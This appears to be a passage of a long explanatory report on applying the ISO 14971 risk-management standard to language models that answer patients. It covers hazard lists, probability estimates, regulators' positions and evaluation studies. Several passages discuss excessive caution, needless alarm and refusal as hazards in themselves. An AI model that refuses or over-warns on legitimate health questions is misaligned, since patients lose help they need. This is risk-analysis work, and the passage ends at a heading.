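# Using ISO 14971 to decide when a general-purpose language model may answer patients, and where its hazard list falls short

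## What ISO 14971 requires and what is being released

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Device makers use it to identify how a product could hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious that harm would be, reduce the risk, and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The current version is the third edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It covers products ranging from implants and syringes to software that serves a medical purpose on its own.

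The standard began as a European text that covered only risk analysis, according to van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind it, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The first full edition, in 2000, also covered controlling risks and monitoring them after sale. A second edition followed in 2007 and a third in December 2019. The third gives more weight to a device's benefits, spells out what a maker must do after release, and for the first time defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour.

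A general-purpose language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, will answer almost any question in fluent prose, including a patient's medical question. ISO 14971 was not written with chatbots in mind, but a model's makers can still apply its process, which starts from a few definitions.

### From a wrong dose to a risk

Suppose a woman with diabetes finds that her blood sugar is high before dinner and asks a chatbot how much insulin to take. The chatbot's answer is several times too large. She believes the answer and injects that dose, and her blood sugar falls so far that she loses consciousness.

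The wrong dose is the hazard, a potential source of harm, even if she closes the window without reading it. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, in this case when she reads the dose and trusts it. The harm is the injury to her health. ISO also counts damage to property and the environment as harm, but that matters little here. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a rare error that kills and a common one that causes a headache can both be serious risks.

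Makers often split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that it then leads to harm. To use invented figures, if one insulin conversation in 10,000 ends with a patient trusting a wrong dose, and one such patient in 20 comes to harm, the probability of harm is 1/10,000 × 1/20, or one in 200,000 conversations. Van Vroonhoven describes the split as helpful but not mandatory. The split suits a chatbot well because the model and its filters mostly affect P1, while P2 depends on things the maker cannot see, such as whether the woman has sugar at hand and someone else in the house.

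A single hazard can also lead to several hazardous situations and harms. A parent might read the same answer and give the dose to a child, which is another hazardous situation. The woman might feel shaky and recover with a glass of juice, or she might have a seizure. Van Vroonhoven wants makers to assess these as separate risks rather than only the worst case, since a milder harm may be common enough to be the larger risk. That is tedious but feasible for an infusion pump with a few dozen ways to fail, whereas a chatbot's maker would have to start from anything a patient might type.

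### The sequence of steps

The maker starts with a plan that includes criteria for which combinations of severity and probability are acceptable. The maker bases these criteria on top management's policy on acceptable risk, and writes them at the start so that nobody can change them later to fit the results. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so two companies could follow it and set different limits for the same insulin error, provided that both respect the law and the state of the art.

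The maker begins the next step, risk analysis, by writing down the intended use (what the product is for, by whom and in what setting) and the misuse it can foresee. It then identifies the features that affect safety, lists the hazards and the sequences of events that could turn them into hazardous situations, and estimates the risk of each. In risk evaluation, the maker compares each estimate with the criteria and must control any risk that does not meet them.

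Risk controls have a fixed order of preference. The maker first looks for an inherently safe design, in which the hazardous situation cannot arise. A chatbot that cannot state insulin doses would be an attempt at this. If such a design is impossible, the maker adds a protective measure, such as a filter that catches doses in a drafted answer. Information for safety, such as a warning to check the dose with a nurse, comes last because it relies on the user to act. The maker has to verify that each control is in place and that it works.

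The risk left after the controls is the residual risk, which the maker judges against the same criteria. If it is still too high and further control is not practicable, the maker may weigh it against the product's medical benefit in a benefit-risk analysis. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the remaining options, according to van Vroonhoven, are to change the product, narrow its intended use (for instance, by excluding a vulnerable group) or abandon development.

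At the end of this stage, the maker must confirm that the controls have not created new risks. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of a dose could also block the advice a patient needs when her blood sugar is dangerously low. The maker must also confirm that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. The risk management file, where the maker keeps its records, has to trace each known hazard through to its controls, but a file can meet this requirement even if it omits a hazard that nobody thought of.

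The maker then considers all the residual risks together, because several small risks can add up to a large one even if each is acceptable alone. Since 2019, the plan has had to state in advance how the maker will judge this overall residual risk and what criteria it will use. These criteria may differ from those for single risks.

Before commercial distribution, the maker conducts a review to confirm that it has carried out the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that it has a system ready for collecting information from use. People with the appropriate authority sign the review report. After release, the maker has to look for information, not just wait for complaints. If it finds a new hazard or an estimate that no longer holds, it reopens the file and may have to act on products already in use.

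### Two gates

For a syringe, that review approves a design for release, and each syringe the factory makes is close to a copy of the last. A language model writes a new answer every time, so approving the model doesn't settle whether a particular answer should reach a particular patient, which is a second decision that needs its own name.

| | Version gate | Answer gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | One model with its prompts, filters and interface | One drafted answer |
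| When it operates | Before a version goes into service | Before the patient sees the answer |
| Evidence | Tests and records from many conversations | The draft and the conversation so far |
| Possible outcomes | Put into service, rework, restrict, abandon | Release, change, escalate to a person, withhold |
| Place in ISO 14971 | The review before commercial distribution | No term of its own |

A version can be fit for release even if one of its answers is not. In the invented example above, a version that misleads one insulin patient in 10,000 might be worth putting into service if its benefits are large enough, but the one answer with the wrong dose should still be withheld.

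The version gate has to cover the prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), filters and interface as well as the model, because they all affect what the patient reads. According to the law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise holds that the maker must evaluate the finished device and that an evaluation of the underlying model is no substitute. However, it is hard to know when there is a new version to review. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) warns in *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that the behaviour of systems built on language models can shift significantly without any explicit design change. A maker that rents its model from another company may find that its product has changed even though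 the maker changed nothing.

The answer gate fits into ISO 14971 only in part. It is a protective measure that the maker designs, verifies and counts in the residual risk, so it is one of the things approved at the version gate. But it is also a judgment about one patient, and the standard excludes similar judgments, namely decisions on using a device in a particular clinical procedure. ISO notes that some of these decisions need a practitioner who knows the individual patient's state of health, or the patient's own opinion. Answering a typed question is hardly a clinical procedure, so the exclusion probably does not apply as written, but the reasoning behind it does. Whether twelve units of insulin is a safe dose depends on this woman's prescription, her last meal and what she has already injected, and no file about conversations in general contains those facts. A maker can use ISO 14971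 to show that its answer gate catches most wrong doses, but the standard gives no rule for deciding an individual case.

### Whom the standard binds

ISO 14971 is voluntary, but device law requires manufacturers to manage risk, and regulators accept the standard as a way to show that they have. In Europe, risk management became an essential requirement under the device directives of the 1990s. Two EU regulations have since replaced those directives, and van Vroonhoven finds that their risk management requirements do not differ in content from the standard's third edition. He was describing his own group's work, but a 2021 European amendment later harmonised the standard with both regulations.

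The duties fall on the manufacturer of a medical device. Under ISO's definition, software is a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or another medical purpose on a fixed list. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and conversation has expressed no such intention, even if many people ask it about insulin. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that people increasingly turn to chatbots for health answers, and the patient-safety organisation ECRI lists this use as a health technology hazard.

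ISO 14971 requires a device maker to plan for misuse it can foresee, but only once the maker has declared a medical purpose. Foreseeable misuse does not turn a product into a device. A chatbot maker that declares no medical purpose therefore has no such duty under the standard, even though few misuses are easier to foresee than a sick person asking a chatbot for advice.

If a second company adds its own prompts to the same model and sells the result under its own name as an adviser for people with diabetes, that company is a manufacturer. ISO's notes to the definition of "manufacturer" expressly include putting products together for a medical purpose. The model's developer is then a supplier, which may use the standard but does not have the manufacturer's duties under it.

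British law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, which the regulator, the MHRA, determines from labels, instructions and promotional material. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on how this applies to language models and published the discussion as *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. One case was Nu, a health coach that the digital healthcare company Numan positions as a wellness tool, outside device law. Numan planned to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought that interpreting an individual's medical data to manage or diagnose a condition could make Nu a medical device. They also thought that "You may have this disease" left the decision with the user, while "You have this disease" did not. They argued that when a model makes the second kind of statement, regulators should look at what the product does and the risks it poses, and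 should not treat a disclaimer or the maker's stated intent as decisive.

That test would cover many general-purpose chatbots, but it is the opinion of workshop delegates, not MHRA policy. It also has weaknesses, because "You may have this disease" can frighten or falsely reassure a patient about as much as the firmer version, and a model can switch between the two from one answer to the next. The delegates' worry about incentives seems stronger. If makers of regulated products restrict what their tools will discuss, patients may move to general chatbots with no such limits. When those chatbots fall outside device law, their makers currently have no duty under the UK device regulations to monitor safety after release. MHRA records the delegates' strong recommendation that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

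A company outside device law can still choose to follow ISO 14971, because ISO allows its use for products that are not medical devices. The standard is therefore often voluntary for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

### New guidance, with language models left out

Makers who want to follow ISO 14971 get little help with the details. ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification published in June 2026 (ISO, 2026), covers how to apply the standard to devices that use machine learning, which is software that learns from data instead of following fixed instructions. It goes through the standard clause by clause and adds no new process or requirements. Its scope excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or other content. The European version has the same exclusion, according to the listing in BSI's *Medical devices.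 Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*.

The certification and consulting organisation NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF argues that language models are machine-learning models, so on a strict reading the scope contradicts the specification's own definitions. NSF is right that language models are machine-learning models. The final draft that ISO (2026) put to a vote in the spring defines a machine-learning device as a medical device that uses machine learning, and its introduction includes generative AI among the techniques in use. But a document can exclude part of a class without contradicting itself. NSF's better point is about borderline products, such as a language model whose only permitted outputs are a few fixed labels, or an image classifier built on a large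 general model. Their makers have to decide whether the exclusion applies and defend that decision in their risk files.

The guidance clearly excludes a chatbot that writes answers for patients. Read literally, the exclusion applies to the whole device, so an ordinary machine-learning filter inside the chatbot is excluded too, although the guidance would cover the same filter in another device.

The line exists partly because the specification assumes models with a limited range of inputs and outputs, a definable right answer and acceptance criteria that a maker can test, as NSF points out. A program that sorts skin images into "suspicious" and "not suspicious" fits those assumptions, but a conversation about insulin fits them only in places. Some of the material is still useful. NSF singles out a 15-row table that links hazards to hazardous situations, harms and possible controls. One of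 its topics is overtrust, which put the woman with diabetes in danger. A chatbot maker can borrow from that table, but would have to justify each borrowing itself.

Despite the exclusion, the full ISO 14971 process applies to a patient-facing model that is a medical device, but its maker lacks the guidance that makers of other machine-learning devices now have.

### Where the regulators stand

In the United States, the main document is FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, dated 18 August 2026. The device-regulation specialist Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it contains 26 questions. They cover a two-axis grid for sorting risks, competency tests loosely modelled on the training of doctors, monitoring after release, underlying models from other suppliers, and systems that act on their own. The paper sets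 no policy, and FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

It also leaves open whether a given generative AI function is a device. Covington considers that question critically important for many developers, and for general-purpose chatbots nearly everything else depends on the answer. The firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. For AI devices more broadly, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance some years later. In the meantime it made policy through individual cases, approving the first advance plans for changing a device's software as early as 2020. The same could happen here, in which case makers would learn more from the first authorisations than from any published document.

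Comments closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that there were more than 500, with a wide variety of advice. In early November, the FDA was still planning to develop a policy, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Britain has come closer to addressing the definition of a medical device. On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA set up, published its recommendations. One is to update the definition so that makers can tell when the law covers their software, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Another is staged authorisation, in which a new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, then receive fuller authorisation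 based on its record in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates of learner drivers. Staged authorisation would make the version gate a series of decisions instead of one. The recommendations are advisory, and the government has promised a separate response.

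## Stating the intended use and building the hazard list

In its 2020 guidance on applying the standard, ISO suggests that a statement of intended use cover the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the setting and the operating principle.

The maker of a hypothetical assistant that telephones people after cataract surgery could state that it calls adults at home in the first four weeks, asks a fixed set of questions about the eye, passes on the clinic's emergency guidance and sends a summary to a nurse. The statement could add that the assistant does not diagnose or discuss other conditions. Nearly every phrase limits the intended use. A similar statement for a general chatbot would cover any condition, any patient and any setting, and some would argue that such a product has no single intended use.

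### From the intended use to a sequence of events

The maker then adds the misuse it can foresee. ISO includes mistakes, deliberate misuse and use for a different medical purpose. For example, a cataract patient on a call could mishear a question, falsely say the eye is fine in order to hang up, or ask about chest pain. Makers can spot much of this by watching people use the product. In an example from ISO, tests of a single-use device show that users understand the warning against reuse but that some are likely to reuse the device anyway. The maker then has to analyse that risk like any other, and may need a control outside the user interface. Patients could likewise understand a chatbot notice that reads "not for emergencies" and still use the chatbot in an emergency.

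The maker then identifies the characteristics that affect safety. ISO provides questions to prompt ideas but warns makers not to use them as a checklist. It also suggests reading incident reports on similar devices and asking what would happen if any function the product depends on did not work properly. The cataract assistant has to hear the patient correctly, keep track of what it has already asked and recognise an emergency. Because it is a language model, it may also answer the same question differently on another day, and it can sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a draft of the machine-learning guidance, gives further examples in its annexes, including some on bias and on how far a device acts on its own.

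From this the maker derives the hazards and the sequences of events that could lead to harm. In ISO's example of a sequence, the insulation on a wire inside an electrical device cracks and exposes the wire, someone switches the device on, and the user opens the cover and is exposed to 220 volts. In the cataract call, the patient might say she sees flashes, which can be a sign of a detaching retina. The speech recognition transcribes this as "rashes", the assistant replies that skin reactions to the drops usually settle, and she decides to wait.

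If the events are independent, the maker can multiply their probabilities to get P1. In a conversation they often aren't. Speech recognition is more likely to make errors when a patient is speaking a second language, and that patient is also less likely to notice that the reply makes no sense. Multiplying the probabilities would then underestimate P1.

A sequence of events can also start when nothing is broken. A defibrillator delivers a shock in normal use, and an accurate list of side effects can persuade someone to stop a medicine she needs. ISO divides faults into random ones, such as a worn part, and systematic ones, which stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers them. A language model's errors are mostly systematic, though chance plays some part in how it words each answer. The maker therefore has to search for the inputs that trigger these errors.

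### Ways of searching for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst splits a product or process into parts, identifies how each could fail and traces the effects. Analysts usually score each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much antibiotic to give a child. One step is to calculate the dose, which could fail if the model doesn't prompt the parent for the child's weight. The child may then get too much or too little, and few parents would notice the omission. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, includes a similar case among its five test vignettes.

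*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to hospital discharge summaries. Eight experts drew up 14 failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, and defined five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then applied the framework in two rounds to 36 summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from real records at Geneva University Hospitals. Agreement between reviewers improved in the second round, reaching moderate to substantial for identifying failure modes and good for scoring severity and detectability. The framework scored 79.2 out of 100 for usability. Trained people can evidently use such a list fairly consistently, but the 36 summaries concerned only four patients, too few to show whether the 14 failure modes cover what goes wrong elsewhere.

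The detectability score probably changes most when the reader is a patient, because a patient usually has nothing to compare a chatbot's answer with. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that marks likely omissions and inventions in medical summaries, and reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians. The clinicians, who can at least compare a summary with the record behind it, caught 50.4% of omissions on their own and 60.3% with the tool. Together, they and the tool covered 79.0%.

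FMEA examines parts one at a time, so it tends to miss failures that arise between them, especially between software and people. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* found signs of this in radiotherapy. Language models proposed 79 failure modes that were not in experts' earlier analyses of an automated planning tool. Only three passed the high-risk threshold, and all concerned unclear roles and accountability.

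A maker who leaves the hazard list to a language model may end up with an incomplete one. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Studies that relied on prompting reported that the models missed rare hazards and produced generic or duplicate entries. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a more controlled approach, but they aim only to improve coverage and show what remains uncertain, not to prove that a list is complete.

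System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals directly with the connections between parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. A simple diagram might show a clinic instructing a chatbot, the chatbot advising a patient, and the patient injecting insulin. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the analyst then checks whether each control action could cause a hazard if it is missing, is wrong, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong duration. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to a product built on language models, uses a similar six-item checklist. The analyst turns each unsafe action into a constraint that the system must obey.

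Suppose a nurse tells the woman with diabetes to take four extra units of insulin for a high reading. An hour later her blood sugar is still high, and she asks a chatbot, which also suggests four units. Either answer would be right on its own, but the first dose is still working, so the second sends her blood sugar too low. An FMEA could easily miss this hazard because neither the nurse nor the chatbot failed. In STPA it counts as advice given at the wrong time, and the resulting constraint is that the chatbot must not suggest a correction dose until it has established when she last injected. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA is meant for hazards like this one, which arise among components that each work as designed, and its cost is the main obstacle to wider use.

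STPA can miss anything that is absent from the diagram, such as a daughter who types the questions for her mother. It also tends to group factual errors coarsely, so that a misplaced decimal point and a drug that does not exist both fall under the single entry "incorrect advice". It gives no probabilities, so the maker still has to estimate them.

Guide-word methods start from a description of what should happen and use a fixed set of words to find ways it could go wrong. One of them, SHARD, uses omission, commission, early, late and value. Suppose a chatbot should tell a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. It might never tell her (omission), or it might tell someone with a pulled muscle to call one (commission). It might give the advice before the patient has described the pain, so she mistakes it for a stock warning (early), or only after six more questions (late). It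 might also send her to the wrong service (value).

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contains a worked SHARD table for a robot that assists with breast imaging, with causes, effects, means of detection and a hazard level for each deviation. Two of the "late" deviations rate only as an annoyance. A language model's late mention of an ambulance would rate far higher, so people can use the guide word to find a deviation but still have to judge how serious it is.

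Analysts also cannot apply guide words to anything the description leaves out. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applied a related method in three projects. In one, the guide word for messages that come too seldom went unused because the diagrams did not specify how often messages should come. Likewise, if a chatbot's description never mentions children, SHARD's five guide words are unlikely to lead analysts to consider them. The 2016 paper concludes that no single technique can find all the hazards.

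### MATRIX and the taking of a medical history

In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) used SHARD to build a hazard list for a history-taking assistant, which asks patients about their symptoms and records the answers. The researchers work at the company Ufonia, the University of York and the NHS Improvement Academy.

Lim and colleagues first identified 17 types of patient input, such as reporting an emergency, chatting about the weather, correcting the assistant's summary or telling it to help with the shopping. For each type, they wrote down how a safe assistant would respond, which gave 28 expected behaviours. They then applied SHARD to those behaviours and derived 40 hazardous scenarios. AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner refined the list in workshops.

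For example, when a patient reports an emergency symptom that belongs to her care pathway, the assistant should acknowledge it, explain the emergency guidance and carry on with its questions. The hazards are that the assistant ignores or plays down the symptom, guesses at a diagnosis, promises something it cannot do, or never explains what she should do next.

Lim and colleagues needed a judge model to check thousands of dialogues against this list. They tested six candidates on 240 synthetic dialogues, which covered ten specialties and eight of the input types. Eighty dialogues were safe, and OpenAI's o1 model had inserted hazards in the other 160. Ten clinicians each labelled 24 dialogues for comparison. The F1 score in the table combines the share of hazards detected with the share of alarms that were correct.

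| Judge | Hazardous dialogues caught | Safe dialogues passed | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 95% | 84% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 84% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 85% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 96% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 95% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% | 0.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed almost no hazards, but it flagged about 13 of the 80 safe dialogues. That rate of false alarms would matter more in a live filter than in a test. The prompt had told all the models to err on the side of finding a hazard.

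Lim and colleagues conclude that Gemini outperformed the clinicians, but the 95% confidence interval for its F1 score (0.938 to 0.977) includes the clinicians' 0.94. A larger limitation is that the prompt told Gemini which hazards to look for. The test therefore shows that Gemini can find listed hazards planted by another model, but not whether it would notice a hazard missing from the list.

In the main experiment, five models each played the assistant in 420 dialogues (2,100 in all), covering 14 of the input types and ten specialties, with three runs of each combination. Llama 3.3 70B played the patient, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every dialogue, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69% of its dialogues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama 3 70B 47% and Llama 3 8B 20%. Across the five models, the pass rate was highest for not claiming to be human (81%) and lowest for emergencies,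 at 33% when the emergency was unrelated to the care pathway and 18% when it was related.

False alarms could explain some of these failures, but not most of the emergency ones. If the judge again flagged 16% of safe dialogues and missed almost no hazards, correcting for false alarms would raise Gemini's share of safe dialogues from 69% to about 82%, while the 18% would rise only to about 21%.

The prompt and the hazard list also conflict in a way that could affect the 33% figure. The prompt told the assistants to ask patients with unrelated emergencies to contact the emergency services, but the hazard list gives "asking them to call an ambulance" as an example of incorrect or ungrounded advice. A model could therefore have failed for following the prompt. A maker would need to find and resolve such a conflict before relying on the scores.

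Newer models have replaced all five since the paper came out in August 2025, so its hazard list is now more useful than its ranking. But the main experiment left out the two input types in which a patient asks a clinical question, because the answers depend heavily on how a particular system works. That would leave 15 types, though the paper reports 14. The wrong insulin dose would belong to one of the missing types, and for a general chatbot those two types would make up most of the hazard list.

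Another limit is that the five models talked only to simulated patients. A human factors researcher checked whether candidate simulators kept to their scripts and ranked 28 transcripts for realism. Then 13 members of the public compared simulated dialogues with real ones, and in three of four pairs most of them chose the simulation as more realistic. They disagreed about what a realistic patient is like, which weakens this evidence. Some expected short, clear answers, while others thought real people are rarely so precise. The specialties were high-volume and low-complexity, and did not include psychiatry or emergency medicine.

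### The same facts in different words

MATRIX mostly varies what patients do, while Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, also varied how they speak. They tested a decision aid that asks about a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. From the US health records of 58,446 people with major depression, they built 60 medical profiles with about eight facts each. They combined these with five ways of speaking, three for levels of health literacy (limited, functional and proficient) and two for depression and illness anxiety. The simulated patients could also be cooperative, distracted or hostile. They ran 500 conversations in total.

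The simulator expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately, according to a judge model whose labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. But the aid matched the patient's words to the right medical concept 81.9% of the time for proficient speakers, 69.6% for functional speakers and 47.6% for limited speakers. The F1 score of its recommendations fell from 0.73 for proficient speakers to 0.48 for limited ones. The aid handled precise terms such as "20 mg of fluoxetine" far more reliably than phrases such as "my morning pill for my nerves", which can mean the same thing.

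An analyst who applied guide words only to the aid's own behaviour could miss this, because every step may work for a patient who uses the expected terms. The hazard list should include the patient's way of speaking as an event in the sequence. The intended use may also need to mention it, since "adults with depression" includes many people with limited health literacy.

Shawon and colleagues also swapped some facts for similar ones, such as hypertension for prehypertension, to see whether reviewers would notice. On these facts, the two annotators' agreement was 0.30 on the kappa scale (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.73 over all facts. Agreement between the humans and the judge model was 0.24, compared with 0.78 overall. Both people and models could therefore miss small substitutions.

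Shawon and colleagues have not yet validated the conversations against real patients. GPT-4.1 also ran both the simulator and the aid, so the two may share blind spots. A gap of 34 percentage points probably reflects a real weakness, but the size of the gap among real patients is unknown.

### Five rows of a hazard list

The table uses the invented cataract assistant again. The last column shows what each row would have to cover if the maker let the assistant answer any health question.

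| Hazard | Sequence of events and hazardous situation | Possible harm | With any health question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | The assistant says to use the anti-inflammatory drops once a day instead of four times, and the patient does so | Inflammation, blurred vision | Every medicine and dose, such as methotrexate daily instead of weekly |
| Omission | The patient asks about a red eye. The assistant explains the redness but does not mention that pain with worsening sight needs same-day care. She later develops both and waits | Untreated infection, loss of sight | Dangers that depend on her history, such as an old blood clot when she asks about an oestrogen pill |
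| False reassurance | The patient reports new flashes, the assistant calls them normal, and she waits | Retinal detachment, loss of sight | The warning signs of any illness |
| Needless alarm | The patient reports mild grittiness, the assistant suggests that the drops are damaging her eye, and she stops them | Inflammation | Any treatment that a frightened patient might abandon |
| Unsupported assumption | The patient says the drops are "fine", the assistant records that she uses them as prescribed, and the nurse does not call | Inflammation from missed doses | Vague accounts of any medicine or symptom |

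A maker that lists only wrong facts would miss other hazards, such as omissions and ambiguous answers. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined clinical notes written by language models, with 12,999 annotated sentences, and found a rate of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o mini. On questions about diagnostic confidence, 31.5% of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete and 6.2% contained inaccurate or clinically significant errors. Grok's answers in the same category were 92.0% accurate, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

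To recognise an omission, someone must first decide what the answer should have contained. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), an omission is the absence of critical facts that a competent expert would consider necessary for the intended task. An eye surgeon could list most of those facts for the cataract call, but when the model has no particular task, it isn't clear which expert to ask.

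Under ISO 14971, needless alarm belongs in the hazard list if it can lead to an injury, so the row in the table continues until the patient stops using her drops. This hazard is easy to leave out because caution seems safe, but *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, classifies excessive caution as an error.

The cataract assistant can avoid many hazards by declining any question unrelated to the eye. Zhou treats advice outside a product's scope as a risk even when it is technically correct, and Lim and colleagues list any attempt to answer such a question as hazardous. Once the intended use covers every health question, this rule no longer applies. The maker then has to list the wrong doses and missed warnings that the rule used to exclude, and refusing to answer can itself become a hazard.

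Some existing rows also change meaning. If the clinic wants a patient with new flashes to come straight to its eye unit, telling her to call an ambulance is a mistake. For a chatbot user with crushing chest pain, the same advice is correct, and omitting it is the hazard. Gangopadhyay and colleagues make the same point about infusion pumps, where the safety implications of a technical failure can depend on the intended use and the patient. A maker that widens the use therefore has to reassess existing rows as well as add new ones.

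The decisive facts about the patient also become harder to anticipate. In the vignettes of *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, the danger lies in details such as a child's weight, an earlier blood clot or long-term steroid treatment. In the methotrexate case, the AI accepted a daily dose from an incorrect pill bottle. The cataract assistant can ask every patient for the few facts that matter after eye surgery, but a general model has to work out from each question which fact could make its answer dangerous, then ask for it.

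## Estimating how severe and how probable the harm is

For each row of the hazard list, the maker next estimates how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. For a chatbot, severity is easier to estimate than probability. Doctors have long experience with the effects of an insulin overdose or a detached retina, but nobody has comparable records of what patients do with a chatbot's answers.

### Severity scales

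Manufacturers usually sort harms into a few levels of severity. A five-level scale might consist of brief discomfort, an injury that heals by itself, an injury that needs treatment, permanent damage, and death. The standard lets manufacturers choose the number of levels and their wording.

A wrong insulin dose can cause harm of any severity depending on the patient, so clinicians must imagine a patient before they can rate how dangerous an answer is, and they seem to imagine different ones. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians rated answers that health workers in Nigeria had written with and without help from a GPT model. They agreed only moderately on safety (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50), and less than on the other qualities they rated. One suggested reason is that raters differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much precautionary wording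 they expect.

Written examples for each level can narrow these differences. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) adds examples to a scale from 0 to 5 that Asgari and colleagues developed for clinical notes. "Stop your insulin" scores 5, and a suggestion to try an over-the-counter saline rinse scores 1.

### P1 and P2 in a conversation

A manufacturer can split the first insulin example into smaller steps. The figures below are invented, but they multiply to the same probability, one in 200,000.

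| Event | Probability, given the events above it |
| --- | --- |
| The model drafts a wrong dose | 1 in 500 insulin conversations |
| The answer gate misses it and she reads it | 1 in 10 |
| She believes it | 1 in 2 |
| She injects it and comes to harm | 1 in 20 |

In that example, the hazardous situation began when she trusted the dose, so P1 covers the first three rows (1 in 10,000) and P2 is 1 in 20. A maker can also count the hazardous situation as beginning when she reads the dose, which makes P1 1 in 5,000 and P2 1 in 40. P1 × P2 is 1 in 200,000 either way, as long as the maker counts her belief exactly once. The second split suits a chatbot better because the maker can test P1 without involving a patient, and her belief falls under P2 with everything else that depends on her.

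The chance that a patient believes a wrong answer is hard to estimate because it isn't independent of the error. Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) warns in *risks associated with use in health and care services* that people give more weight to information that confirms what they already think, and that this can affect how they phrase a question and how they read the reply. A woman who suspects she needs a large dose may phrase her question in a way that leads the model to suggest one, and then readily believe the answer. The directorate adds that wrong answers are more likely to go unnoticed when the model presents them with great confidence. *Performance of ChatGPT in dental implant treatment planning* cites research in which users tended to put high trust in answers of fairly low accuracy. A maker should therefore estimate P2 for the patients who get wrong answers, since they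 may be more trusting than the average user.

Medical research gives better figures for what happens once a patient acts. Doshi cites a study of people on direct oral anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, in which clot-related events rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years when patients interrupted treatment on their own. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop for a month, the added probability of such an event is about (21.6 − 1.0) / 100 / 12, or 1.7%. This assumes that the rate is steady over time and that people who stop are otherwise like those who continue. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the estimate is still a far better starting point than a guess.

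The wording of an answer can also affect P2. In another study that Doshi cites, 84.4% of caregivers made a dosing error, and the odds of an error were 4.6 times as high with teaspoons as with millilitres. A chatbot that gives the dose of a child's medicine in teaspoons therefore makes harm more likely than one that gives it in millilitres, even if the dose is correct.

Subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway, as in the anticoagulant example, matters even more for suicide. Some users of any mental health chatbot will die by suicide, as do some people in outpatient therapy. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) argues that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. Answering it requires an estimate of how many users would have died without the chatbot, as well as a count of those who did die.

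### Per answer, per conversation or per patient

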